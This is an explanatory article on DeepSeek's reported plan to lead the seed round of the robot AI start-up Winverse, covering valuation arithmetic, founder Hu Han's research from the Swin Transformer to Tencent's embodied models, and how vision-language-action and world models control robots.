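# DeepSeek's investment in the robot AI start-up Winverse

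## What was reported, and the terms it uses

On 12 October 2026 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek, one of China's leading artificial intelligence (AI) labs, had agreed to lead the first funding round of Winverse AI, a months-old start-up that builds AI for robots. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the deal was not final and the valuation and investors could still change. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in English the same day in *DeepSeek to back ex-Tencent scientist’s $400mn robot AI lab*, on the technology news site The Next Web.

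Chinese outlets followed within hours. *DeepSeek大手笔布局机器人AI，领投腾讯前科学家创业公司* (凤凰网科技, 2026) and *梁文锋又要投一家机器人公司* (刘, 2026) both credited Bloomberg. *DeepSeek拟领投前腾讯科学家创办的机器人AI初创公司* (杨, 2026) named no original source but gave the same terms, caveats and unanswered requests for comment, so it very probably draws on Bloomberg too. The agreement between these accounts therefore adds little evidence, because they all rest on one report and its unnamed sources.

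The $400 million in the headlines is the approximate value the deal would put on the whole of Winverse, including the new money. The round itself was worth tens of millions of dollars, and DeepSeek would supply only part of that because other investors had also committed.

### The parties

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that develops large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and releases many of them for anyone to download and run. Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using machine learning. High-Flyer set up an AI research group in 2023 and spun it off that July as DeepSeek, which took no outside investment until spring 2026, according to The Information.

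Winverse AI was founded in 2026 and was still in "stealth" in October, meaning it had announced no product. 李 (2026), in *DeepSeek拟领投前腾讯AI科学家创业项目，Winverse AI估值或达4亿美元*, described its aim as models that let robots understand spoken instructions and handle complicated real-world tasks, but henry (2026), in *梁文锋又投了一个腾讯机器人旧将*, pointed out that nobody outside the company yet knew its product plans. Winverse is probably registered in China as Shanghai Wenyu Wali Technology, which 叶 (2026), in *梁文锋再出手，DeepSeek传来大消息*, linked to it through trademark filings.

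Hu Han, the founder, is a computer vision researcher with two degrees from Tsinghua University in Beijing. He joined Microsoft Research Asia in December 2016 after a period at Baidu, according to his homepage from his years at the lab. He is best known for the Swin Transformer, a 2021 design for image recognition that won the best paper award at the International Conference on Computer Vision. He later moved to the internet company Tencent, where he ran the teams for vision-language models and for robot models. 凤凰网科技 and 杨 give his title there as chief scientist, while 刘, who relied on Hu's GitHub page for his career history, gives it as "distinguished scientist".

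Long-Z Investments, the only other investor that the reports named, is an investment arm of Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery. Its Chinese name is 龙珠, which English-language articles also spell Longzhu. Yicai Global's *Meituan Invests in Second Chinese Embodied AI Firm in as Many Months* distinguishes it from Meituan's other venture arm, Meituan Corporate Venture, so a report that Meituan has invested may not mean that Long-Z has. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) ranked Meituan and its affiliates as the most active investors in embodied AI (AI for robots) among China's internet giants, with stakes in seven companies.

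### Seed rounds, lead investors and valuations

A start-up raises money by creating new shares and selling them. A seed round is its first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, and may appear in Chinese records as an angel round. The lead investor negotiates the price and other terms, which the other investors usually accept. The lead investor often puts in the most money but is not required to.

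The post-money valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares after the sale. Suppose a company's founders and staff own all 9 million of its shares, and investors buy 1 million new ones from the company at $40 each, for a total of $40 million. The company now has 10 million shares, so its post-money valuation is $400 million, and the investors own 10% of it. The pre-money valuation is the company's value before the investment at the same share price, which is $360 million (9 million shares at $40).

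Two short rules follow:

- pre-money valuation = post-money valuation − new money
- new investors' share = new money ÷ post-money valuation

If the lead investor in the example supplied $25 million of the $40 million, it would own 6.25% of the company, and the other investors would split 3.75%. Leading a round at a $400 million valuation can therefore mean buying a rather small piece of the company. Nobody in the example has paid $360 million for the 9 million older shares. The valuation applies to them the price that a few buyers agreed to pay for the new shares, which for a firm without a product is mostly a bet on its people.

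Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) reported that Generalist AI, an American firm that also makes AI models for robots, had raised $400 million in a June 2026 deal at a valuation of $2 billion, "including the money raised". By the rules above, Generalist was worth $1.6 billion before the round, and the new money bought about a fifth of it. Generalist received its $400 million as cash to spend on research, whereas Winverse's $400 million is the company's valuation, and Winverse would receive only the tens of millions.

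### The vocabulary of robot AI

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm or a humanoid. Unlike a chatbot, which can work entirely in text, an embodied system has to handle objects that slip or are in unexpected places, and its errors have physical results.

Most current work in the field starts from foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, instead of building a new model for each. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known examples. 李 noted that robots need different training from text models, and the next three terms describe the difference.

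A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of a kitchen table and the question "Where is the cup?", it might output "The cup is to the left of the plate." It may also be able to list the steps for clearing the table, but its output is still text, which cannot drive a motor.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) closes that gap. It takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs how far to move the robot's arm in the next fraction of a second and whether to open or close the gripper. The robot moves, the cameras take new images, and the model outputs the next movement. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or has failed.

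A world model predicts how a scene will change, often in response to a given action. Given an image of the same table and an instruction for the arm to push the cup ten centimetres to the right, it would predict the next images, perhaps with the cup against the plate. A robot can use such predictions to compare possible actions before trying any, and developers can use them for practice at low cost, without breaking real objects.

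These approaches can be used together. 证券时报's *DeepSeek，再投一家机器人公司* describes the robot maker Unitree, also in Hangzhou, as betting on both VLAs and "world-action models", which combine predicting a scene with choosing a movement. 虎嗅's *梁文锋和Winverse之间，早就搭好了一座桥* (2026) reports that Hu named embodied AI and world models as his direction when he left Tencent in late July. This describes a field of work but not what kind of model Winverse will build or sell.

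### Why "body" and "brain" often come from different firms

People in the industry call the physical robot the "body" and the AI that decides what it does the "brain". According to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026), Unitree develops its own motors, reducers (gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement), controllers and laser distance sensors, as well as software for perception and motion control. Such a business depends on mechanical engineering, suppliers and factories, whereas developing a brain depends on researchers, training data and large numbers of AI chips, much of which an AI lab already has.

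Companies that make large AI models therefore usually leave the hardware to others and work with robot makers on perception, planning and decisions, according to 证券时报. 虎嗅 applied this pattern to DeepSeek, which it said lacks hardware, a supply chain and the means to collect data from real robots. It imagined Unitree supplying the body, Winverse the brain, and DeepSeek the computing power and the underlying foundation models. None of the companies has announced such a plan. henry thought it too early to treat Winverse as a maker of robot brains.

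Companies that make robot bodies are also moving into developing the brain. Unitree planned in its listing prospectus to spend nearly half of the proceeds on developing models, 证券时报 reported, and another Chinese robot maker, 云深处科技 (Deep Robotics), intended to spend about 90% of the 2.5 billion yuan it hoped to raise on the brain and its infrastructure. Such body makers are future competitors for a company like Winverse as well as possible customers. They are spending on the brain because China looks weaker there. Constantin wrote that China leads in building robot bodies, while American firms focused on the AI, such as Skild AI and Physical Intelligence, already have valuations in the billions of dollars.

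In *美团龙珠王新宇：AI投资仍处早期 具身智能有望迎来非线性增长* (郑 and 杨, 2026), Wang Xinyu, a partner at Long-Z, said that robot hardware still had to become more consistent and stable, and that the brain had to get better at generalising, which means coping with situations unlike those in its training. For now, he put basic technology and engineering ahead of the number of robots shipped.

### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

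- 17 July 2023: High-Flyer's AI research group becomes a separate company, DeepSeek.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases its R1 model and a chatbot, which make it known worldwide.
- May 2026: Liang tells prospective investors that embodied AI is very likely DeepSeek's end point, according to 证券时报.
- 16 June 2026: National Business Daily, the newspaper for which 叶 writes, reports that DeepSeek has completed its first round of outside funding.
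- 14 July 2026: The Information reports that DeepSeek is raising a second round.
- Late July 2026: Hu Han leaves Tencent to start a company.
- 6 August 2026: Baptista, for Reuters, reports from a stock-exchange filing that DeepSeek has put 140.8 million yuan ($20.8 million) into Unitree's stock-market listing.
- 31 August 2026: Shanghai Wenyu Wali Technology comes into existence, by the date in 智东西's *DeepSeek悄悄投了一家机器人新公司* (2026).
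- September 2026: Tests put general-purpose AI models in control of robot arms.
- 12 October 2026: Bloomberg reports that DeepSeek has agreed to lead Winverse's seed round.
- 15 October 2026: Wenyu Wali applies for the trademark "Winverse", as 叶 later found.
- 18 October 2026: henry relays an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek will also back a robot start-up of Yu Tao, another former Tencent researcher.
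- 1 December 2026: DeepSeek advertises jobs that involve embodied AI.
- 3 December 2026: DeepSeek becomes a shareholder of Wenyu Wali, with 1.2512%, according to company records that 智东西 cited four days later.
- 8 December 2026: 叶 publishes the trademark link between Wenyu Wali and Winverse, and notes that Hu is not among Wenyu Wali's direct shareholders.

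## Hu Han's research from image recognition to robot models, 2014 to July 2026

Most of Hu Han's published work is about how computers interpret images. He began publishing papers on robots only in his last few months at Tencent.

### From Tsinghua to Tencent

Hu earned both his degrees in Tsinghua's Department of Automation, the first in 2008 and the doctorate in 2014, according to 叶. Hu writes on his homepage that his thesis won an award from the China Association of Artificial Intelligence and that he spent about half a year at the University of Pennsylvania as a visiting student. He then worked at Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning. He joined Microsoft Research Asia in December 2016 and rose to principal researcher and research manager.

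That version of the homepage ends with Hu's time at Microsoft, so the details of his Tencent years come from other people's accounts. 虎嗅 says he joined Tencent in January 2025, which fits the "early 2025" that Cheng gives in *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change*, an article on the business site KrASIA. Two titles are reported for him at Tencent. "Distinguished scientist" (杰出科学家) is more likely to be right, because it comes from a newer version of Hu's own page and 虎嗅 also uses it. 刘 also reports, citing that page, that Hu had been technical lead for the language model of Hunyuan, Tencent's AI model programme, and had founded its speech team.

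### The Swin Transformer

Until about 2020, most image models were convolutional networks, which pass small filters across a picture. Language models used a different design, the Transformer, which relies on a calculation called attention. For each word, the model works out how relevant every other word is and mixes in information from the relevant ones. Hu wanted one design for both images and language. In 2017 he co-wrote a paper that brought relations between objects into object detection, according to 虎嗅. But early attempts by Hu and by the Transformer's inventors did not produce a practical Transformer for vision, according to his profile by Innovators Under 35, an award programme of MIT Technology Review.

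The Vision Transformer (ViT), which Google researchers published in 2020, cut an image into square patches and treated the patches as words. It classified images well but worked at a single coarse resolution, although objects in a picture can be tiny or fill the frame. The computation it needed also grew with the square of the number of patches, which made large images very demanding to process. In *Swin Transformer*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried to remove both weaknesses. Hu was one of four equal first contributors and the paper's contact person.

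For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the smallest version of the model works as follows:

1. The model cuts the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, which gives a grid of 56 by 56, or 3,136 patches. Each patch holds 48 colour values (16 pixels with three colours each), which the model converts into a list of 96 numbers.
2. It divides the grid into 64 windows of 7 by 7 patches and computes attention only inside each window. A patch is therefore compared with 49 patches instead of 3,136.
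3. In the next layer it moves the window borders by three patches in each direction. Patches that lay on opposite sides of a border now share a window and can exchange information. The layers alternate between the two positions, and the name "Swin" comes from "shifted windows".
4. At three points in the network it merges each block of 2 by 2 neighbouring patches into one, with a list of numbers twice as long. The grid shrinks from 56 by 56 to 28, 14 and finally 7 patches a side. The windows still hold 7 by 7 patches, so each covers more of the picture, and at the end a single window covers all of it.

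The fine early grids help with small objects and the coarse later ones with large objects. Shifting the borders leaves incomplete windows along the edges and raises the number of windows from 64 to 81. Liu and colleagues avoided the extra work by moving the leftover strips to the opposite edge to fill the incomplete windows. They also blocked attention between patches that are not real neighbours.

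The saving follows from two formulas in the paper, for a grid of h by w patches with C numbers per patch and windows M patches wide:

- attention across the whole image: 4hwC² + 2(hw)²C
- attention inside windows: 4hwC² + 2M²hwC

The first term, which is the same in both, covers preparing each patch for comparison and processing the result, and it grows in proportion to the number of patches. The second term covers the comparisons. Without windows, the model compares every patch with every other patch in the image, so the term includes the square of hw. With windows, it compares each patch only with the M² patches in its window, and M stays fixed at 7 however large the image is.

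With h = w = 56, C = 96 and M = 7, the totals are:

- whole image: 0.1156 billion + 1.8882 billion ≈ 2.00 billion operations
- windows: 0.1156 billion + 0.0295 billion ≈ 0.145 billion operations

Windows cut the computation in one attention layer by a factor of nearly 14. Doubling the image's height and width increases the operations needed for attention across the whole image 15-fold, to about 30.7 billion, while the window version needs exactly four times as many as before, or 0.58 billion.

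The results set records in 2021. The largest model ranked the correct label first for 87.3% of test images in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. On COCO, which tests whether a model can find objects and draw boxes around them, it scored 58.7, 2.7 points above the previous best. On ADE20K, which tests whether a model can label every pixel, it scored 53.5, 3.2 points above the previous best.

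Liu and colleagues also trained the smallest model without the shift to measure its effect. ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.2%, the COCO score from 50.5 to 47.7 and the ADE20K score from 46.1 to 43.3. The shift barely slowed the model, which processed 755 images a second with it and 770 without. An older method, in which every patch has its own window centred on it, was about as accurate but processed only 488 images a second. The shift was as much good engineering as a new idea, since it suited the way graphics chips read memory.

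Other researchers soon adopted Swin's design. Most of its early successors replaced only the shift, using some other way to pass information between windows, according to *What Makes for Hierarchical Vision Transformer?* (2021). Hu's own teams later moved away from the design, and the robot models he supervised at Tencent in 2026 process images with a version of the plain ViT that accepts images of any size. This is probably because a language model takes its input as one long sequence, so it has less use for the stack of finer and coarser maps that made Swin strong at detecting objects. Swin's records have since been broken, and Winverse will not necessarily use anything like it.

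### SimMIM and Swin Transformer V2

Larger models need more training data, and people had to label the images in collections such as ImageNet by hand. Later in 2021, *SimMIM*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, showed a simple way to train on images without labels. The method hides random parts of a picture and trains the model to fill them in, much as some language models learn by guessing missing words. Hu was the last of the eight authors and one of four who contributed equally.

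Earlier versions of this idea had complicated parts, such as a separate model that turned image patches into a fixed vocabulary of visual "words" for the main model to predict. Xie and colleagues tested which parts mattered and found that they could drop most of them. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng and colleagues, 2022), which Hu also co-wrote, summarises the simpler method. The method hides fairly large squares of the image, for example 32 pixels wide, and feeds the visible and hidden positions into the model together. A single simple layer then predicts the red, green and blue values of the missing pixels, and training reduces the average difference between the predicted and real values. The squares need to be large because a model can fill small gaps by copying nearby colours, without learning what objects look like.

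After this training and a further round with labels, a standard ViT reached 83.8% on ImageNet, 0.6 points more than the best earlier method of this kind. A larger Swin model with about 650 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) reached 87.1%, nearly matching the original Swin's 87.3%. The original had first trained on 14.2 million labelled images, while the new model used only the 1.28 million in the smaller ImageNet set.

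Swin Transformer V2, which Hu and eleven co-authors presented at a conference in 2022, applied the method to a much bigger model. The largest Swin of 2021 had 197 million parameters and the largest V2 had 3 billion. Three changes made that possible:

- In the first design, the signal grew from layer to layer, and in very large models it grew so much that training broke down. V2 rescales the output of each layer before adding it to the signal. It also compares patches by a measure (the cosine) that ignores how large their numbers are.
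- The first design stored a learned adjustment for each distance between two patches in a window, which fitted only one window size. V2 computes the adjustment with a small network, so a model that has trained on small images can move to large ones, up to 1,536 pixels a side.
- The team used SimMIM for part of the training, which reduced the need for labelled images.

The COCO score rose to 63.1 and the ADE20K score to 59.9. 虎嗅 observes that Hu's main subject then shifted from designing better vision networks to making models larger and keeping their training stable. The titles in his dblp bibliography entry, *Han Hu 0001*, support this. In 2023 and 2024 he co-authored papers on training language models with 8-bit numbers to save memory and computing time, on the mathematical skills of language models, and on generating video.

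### The Tencent models

Most of Hu's 2025 papers were about models that combine images and language. Those listed on dblp include X-Omni, which applied reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to image generation; R-4B, a model that chooses whether to reason before answering; and GeoVista, which searches the web to work out where a photograph was taken. Rao Yongming, a co-author of X-Omni and GeoVista, led the two robot projects that Hu supervised in 2026.

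*HY-Embodied-0.5* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first of these in April, a family of vision-language models for robots. The models can, for example, point to the handle of a mug or estimate a distance. The small version has 4 billion parameters but uses only 2 billion at a time, so it can run on the robot itself. The large version has 407 billion and uses 32 billion at a time.

Intensive training on images tends to damage a small model's language ability, so the team copied the language model's parameters before the visual training. Image data runs through the copy and text through the original, and the two exchange information through attention. This doubles the number of parameters but barely slows the model, because each piece of input uses only one set. The small model also learned from the large one. It generated its own answers, and training moved its prediction for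 each word towards the large model's prediction at the same point. This corrected the mistakes the small model tended to make.

Yu and colleagues tested both versions on 22 public benchmarks. The small model averaged 58.0%, about 10 points more than Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B, and came first among models of similar size on 16 of the 22. It won 12 of the 14 tests of perception and spatial understanding but only four of the eight on embodied tasks, where it lost both planning tests and the one on predicting the path of a robot's gripper. The large model averaged 67.0%, against 63.6% for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and 66.2% for ByteDance's Seed 2.0. It came first on only seven tests, and its 0.8-point lead over Seed is slight, particularly as Tencent ran the comparison itself.

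In July, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presented the successor and named Hu as one of two project supervisors. The new model's network has many specialised parts and uses only those that suit the input, about 3 billion parameters at a time. The team kept the previous model's basic training data and concentrated on the later stages of training, adding examples of physical cause and effect, robots failing at a task, and finding a way through a building. In one example, the model watches a robot arm miss a blue cylinder and advises it to pull back, line up the gripper and try again.

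Against three models of similar scale, the model came first on 19 of 38 benchmarks and second on 11 more. Its average score was 8.4% higher than the small April model's and close to that of the large one, which uses about ten times as many parameters at once. On a test of following spoken-style directions through simulated buildings, it beat all other methods that use only ordinary colour cameras. The model interprets scenes and gives directions in text, and none of these tests required it to move an arm.

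Tencent teams also built on the April model in *RxBrain* (2026). *RxBrain* plans each step of a task by writing what the robot should do and generating an image of how the scene should look afterwards, which brings a vision-language model close to a world model.

### His departure in July 2026

Hu was in charge of Hunyuan's multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, until Tencent reorganised its AI research in the second half of 2025. Both 虎嗅 and Cheng report that he then moved to Frontier, a research group in the language model department. There he worked on multimodal understanding, took part in early research on world models and reported to Yao Shunyu, who was also a sponsor of HY-Embodied-0.5. Hu resigned in July 2026, and Tian Yonglong, a former OpenAI researcher, took over his work.

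Neither account gives his reason for leaving. He may have left because his role was smaller after the reorganisation, or equally because investors were eager to fund robot start-ups. A dispute over the subject of research seems less likely, because Hu named embodied AI and world models as his direction, and Cheng thought that Hunyuan might also turn towards world models after the change. 虎嗅 also reports a rumour that Hu was working on lower-level infrastructure and on making models run faster. That business would be closer to supplying tools for robot AI than to building a robot's brain.

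### Former colleagues at DeepSeek

Xie Zhenda, SimMIM's first author, now works at DeepSeek. He wrote the paper while a student at Tsinghua and a long-term intern at Microsoft Research Asia, according to 虎嗅, which also found his name on the reports for DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models. dblp lists six joint conference papers by Xie and Hu in 2022 and 2023, including SimMIM and Swin Transformer V2, and 虎嗅 adds another from 2020.

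Xie is also the first author of *mHC* (2025), a DeepSeek paper on keeping very large models stable during training. In most deep networks, each layer adds its output to a running signal that passes through the whole model. A newer method, Hyper-Connections, splits this signal into several parallel streams and lets the model learn how to mix them. This improves results, but over many layers the mixing can amplify the signal until training fails. *mHC* allows only mixtures in which each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones and each old stream has the same total weight across the new ones. Applying several such mixtures in a row gives another mixture of the same kind, so the signal cannot grow out of control however deep the network is. DeepSeek has since built the method into its current generation of models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

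The problem resembles the one that Xie, Hu and their colleagues faced with Swin Transformer V2, but the solution is different. Wei Yixuan, another author of both Swin papers, also co-wrote mHC. 虎嗅 concludes that Hu's old group had trained people in the kind of research that DeepSeek values most, and that Liang Wenfeng could therefore learn what Hu was like with almost no effort.

The shared papers are public, and they make it very likely that people inside DeepSeek knew Hu's work at first hand. But no report has named Xie or Wei as having introduced Hu to Liang or advised on the investment, and the "bridge" in 虎嗅's headline is its writer's interpretation. Hu and Liang could easily have met without help from a former intern, since Hu had won one of the best-known prizes in computer vision and Liang, according to 虎嗅, was meeting many founders of embodied AI companies at the time.

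### Evidence on robot control

One experiment in the April paper is the strongest evidence that Hu's teams could make a robot move. Yu and colleagues turned the small model into a vision-language-action model by adding a component that outputs movements. They trained it first on 5,000 hours of recordings from UMI, a hand-held gripper that people use to demonstrate tasks without a robot, and then on 300 to 700 demonstrations of each test task on a real two-armed robot. For comparison, they trained π0 and π0.5, two models from the American firm Physical Intelligence, on the same robot demonstrations. Each model attempted each task 20 times, with the objects in random starting positions.

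| Task | HY-Embodied-0.5 | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing that requires a precise fit | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| Stacking tableware | 80% | 60% | 85% |
| Hanging up mugs | 75% | 45% | 50% |

Tencent's model succeeded in 48 of its 60 attempts, π0.5 in 44 and π0 in 37. Compared with π0.5, it tied on one task, lost another by one attempt and won the third, hanging up mugs, by five. Two models equally good at hanging up mugs would still differ by five or more successes in 20 attempts each about 14% of the time. The result therefore suggests that Tencent's model was roughly level with π0.5, which is respectable for a first attempt, but it is little evidence that the model was better.

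The robot had already been trained on all three tasks, and the trials tested whether it could repeat them with the objects moved. That is much easier than handling unfamiliar objects or following a new instruction in someone's kitchen. The trials also took place in Tencent's laboratory, with Tencent's data and computing power, which Hu could not simply take with him.

It is hard to judge how much Hu personally contributed to the result. The paper lists him as project supervisor, below three sponsors and above Rao, the project leader, and lists four other people as core contributors. This is good evidence that he can direct a team that gets a robot arm to work. His technical reputation still comes from his work on vision and on training large models, and a start-up in this field also needs people who have spent years working with robots.

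## How AI models learn to control robots, 2022 to 2026

Winverse has published no designs, models or test results. Other robot AI companies build vision-language-action models (VLAs), world models or combinations of the two. Their work shows what these systems involve and how well they performed in 2026, but Winverse's product may be quite different.

Google's RT-1 (December 2022) was a small Transformer that learned from recordings of robots. Google's RT-2 (2023) started instead from a large vision-language model (VLM), so that the robot could use what the model had learned from the web. OpenVLA (2024), a free model with 7 billion parameters, clearly beat a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 on one robot and roughly matched it on another. In October 2024, Physical Intelligence introduced π0, which produced movements in a new way and could control robots fast enough to fold laundry.

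### From camera images to movements

π0 has the basic structure that many later VLAs share. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe a cycle that runs as follows:

1. Two or three cameras photograph the scene, and sensors read the angle of each of the robot's joints. A person supplies an instruction, such as "fold the shirt".
2. The backbone, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, turns the images and the words into lists of numbers and relates them to each other through attention.
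3. A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", combines the backbone's results with the joint angles. It outputs an "action chunk", which contains the next 50 movements.
4. The robot carries out the first 25 movements, which takes half a second. The cameras then take new images, and the model replaces the remaining movements with a new chunk.

The model outputs movements in chunks because it runs too slowly to compute them one at a time. A robot arm's movement often consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. At 50 movements a second, the model has to supply 350 numbers a second. One run of π0 takes 73 milliseconds on a powerful consumer graphics card, so if each run produced a single movement, the robot would get fewer than 14 movements a second. A chunk of 50 covers a full second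 of motion, which gives the model plenty of time to compute the next chunk.

The disadvantage is that the robot does not react to new images while it carries out a chunk. If a cup slips just after the cameras take their pictures, the arm may continue for half a second as if the cup were still in the gripper. The robot also keeps moving while the model computes, so the start of each new chunk is out of date by the time it is ready. Physical Intelligence trained its newer model, π0.7, with simulated delays of up to 12 movements, or 240 milliseconds, so that each new chunk continues smoothly from the movements already under way.

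### Movements as tokens

Language models produce text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A VLA can produce movements in the same way if its developers first turn the movements into tokens. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey by Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes how RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA all do this by dividing the range of each number that describes a movement into bins.

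OpenVLA uses 256 bins for each of the seven numbers. Its developers gave each bin a token by overwriting the 256 least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary. The model outputs seven tokens, one after another, and software turns each back into a number.

The width of the bins limits the robot's precision. Suppose an arm almost never moves more than 2.5 centimetres in either direction in one step. Dividing that 5-centimetre range into 256 bins makes each bin about 0.2 millimetres wide. RT-2 set the ends of the range at the smallest and largest values in the training data, so a few unusual movements of 25 centimetres in each direction would have made each bin ten times as wide. OpenVLA avoided this by ignoring the highest and lowest 1% of values when setting the range.

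With tokens, developers can train a robot model almost exactly as they train a language model, by having it predict the next token. But the model has to produce the tokens one at a time. On the same type of graphics card, OpenVLA produced about six movements, or 42 tokens, a second, far fewer than the 350 in the example above.

A later method, FAST, reduces the number of tokens. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that FAST applies the kind of mathematical transform that JPEG uses to compress photographs, then merges common combinations into single tokens. Smooth movements compress well, so a few tokens can describe a whole series of them.

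### Flow matching

π0 produces all the numbers in a chunk together, without bins. It starts from random numbers and changes them step by step into a usable movement, much as image generators turn random noise into a picture. The technique is called flow matching.

Flow matching starts from random numbers partly because a task often has several good solutions. For example, a robot arm can reach around a bottle on the left or the right. A model that learned to output the average of its training examples would steer the arm into the bottle. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to the left path and others to the right. Tokens can also represent both options, but only at the precision of the bins.

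In training, the computer mixes a recorded chunk with noise and trains the network to output the direction from the noise to the recording:

- mixture: A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε
- training objective: minimise L(θ) = E ‖v_θ(A^τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the recorded chunk, or 350 numbers in the example of 50 movements with seven numbers each.
- ε is a set of random numbers of the same size.
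- τ is the share of the recording in the mixture, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the pure recording).
- o is the observation: the images, the instruction and the joint angles.
- v_θ is the network's output, and θ stands for its parameters.
- E ‖…‖² is the squared error, averaged over many recordings, noise samples and values of τ.

Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but their other formulas work only with A − ε, so this is evidently a sign error.

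To use the trained network, the computer starts with pure noise and repeatedly adds a small step in the direction that the network outputs:

- A^(τ+δ) = A^τ + δ · v_θ(A^τ, o), with δ = 0.1

If the recorded value of one number is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. At τ = 0.25 the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the network should still output 1.2. In use, each of the ten steps adds 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12, which takes the number from −0.4 to 0.8. In a real model the direction changes somewhat from step to step, because the network has to estimate it without the recording.

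The backbone processes the images and the instruction once per chunk, in 46 milliseconds, and the computer stores the result. Only the small action expert runs at each of the ten steps, which takes 27 milliseconds in total. π0.7 needs five steps. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the robot's most recent movements instead of noise, since the next movements are usually similar.

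Developers can now combine the two methods. In π0.7, the backbone learns by predicting FAST tokens, because this training is more stable, while a flow-matching action expert produces the robot's movements. The action expert can use the backbone's results, but training it does not change the backbone's parameters, which protects what the backbone learned from the web.

### Predicting the scene as well as the movement

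A VLA learns which movement to make from an image, but its basic training does not require it to predict how that movement will change the scene. *Zero-WAM* (2026) describes world-action models, which also predict this change, either as future images or in a compressed form. This approach may be relevant to Winverse because Hu Han has stated an interest in world models.

*From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, distinguishes four designs:

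- **Video first:** one model generates images of the next stages of the task, and another works out which movements would lead from each image to the next.
- **Video features:** a video model begins the prediction but does not finish the pictures. The action part uses its intermediate results.
- **Joint generation:** a single model generates the video and the movements together.
- **Prediction as practice:** the model learns to predict future images during training, but the robot uses only the movements.

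The main attraction of the video-first design is that its video model can learn from ordinary video, which contains no robot commands but shows how cups fall and cloth folds. Only the part that turns images into movements needs robot recordings.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) tested joint generation with DreamZero, a model with 14 billion parameters. DreamZero scored more than twice as high as leading VLAs on kinds of movement missing from its training. Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing things, with no robot data, raised its scores on unseen tasks by more than 42% in relative terms, which would turn a score of 40% into about 57%. The model also adapted to a new type of robot after 30 minutes of recordings of that robot handling objects without a set task.

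But video prediction is slow. DreamZero's developers had to make the model 38 times faster to reach seven updates a second. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reduces the computation by training a video model to predict in a single step. In its developers' own tests on a real two-armed robot, its success rate on tasks it had not practised was 18.5 percentage points higher than the best competitor's. According to *ZimaBlue* (2026), another weakness of joint designs is that they predict scenes and movements over the same short period, although a scene changes over seconds and a motor may need correcting many times a second.

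In *UnifoLM-WMA-0* (2025), the robot maker Unitree uses one world model both to generate artificial training data and to predict what will happen next while the robot chooses its movements. π0.7 is a VLA, but a separate world model can supply it with images of how the scene should look a few seconds later. VLAs and world-action models are therefore no longer clearly distinct, and a start-up could reasonably describe its work as either.

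### Keeping a humanoid on its feet

A robot arm bolted to a table cannot fall over, so it needs only a simple controller that drives each joint towards the position the model outputs. A humanoid has to correct its balance constantly and cannot wait half a second for the model's next chunk of actions.

Developers therefore often use a separate program to keep the robot balanced. *Fiatlux* (2026), a test in which a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, shows this division of work on Unitree's G1, a robot with 29 joints in its body. Nvidia's VLA GR00T N1.7 sets the positions of the arms directly. For the rest of the body, it sends only general commands for where to go, how high to stand and how to hold the torso. A whole-body controller turns these into leg and waist movements 50 times a second.

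World-action models can use the same arrangement. The model in *ω-0* (2026) outputs compact codes for whole-body movements, and a controller called SONIC converts them into motion. Controllers are also becoming more general. *BFM-Zero* describes a controller trained by reinforcement learning that can follow a movement, reach a pose or pursue a stated reward on a real G1 without retraining for each task.

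This division suits a company that makes only the brain. Winverse could in principle leave balance to the robot's maker and concentrate on what the hands should do, or it could start with fixed arms, which do not need to balance. But the brain still has to send commands that each robot's controller can use, and those commands differ between makers.

### Where the training data comes from

Language models learn from text that people had already put on the web for other reasons, but very little robot data is available this way. A useful recording has to include both camera images and the exact movements the robot made, and it works best for one kind of robot. For example, OpenVLA's vision and language components had probably learned from trillions of tokens from the web, while its robot training used 970,000 demonstrations that many laboratories had pooled.

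In **teleoperation**, a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records everything. This supplies exactly what a VLA needs, but each hour of data takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time, plus time to put the objects back. π0 used about 10,000 hours of demonstrations from seven robot set-ups, covering 68 tasks. One person recording 2,000 hours a year would need five years to produce that much. The amount of data used is growing quickly. *UniWAM* (2026) cites a Xiaomi model from July 2026 that learned from more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. Hand-held grippers, like those behind the 5,000 hours that Hu's team at Tencent used, remove the need for a robot, but a person still has to do the recording.

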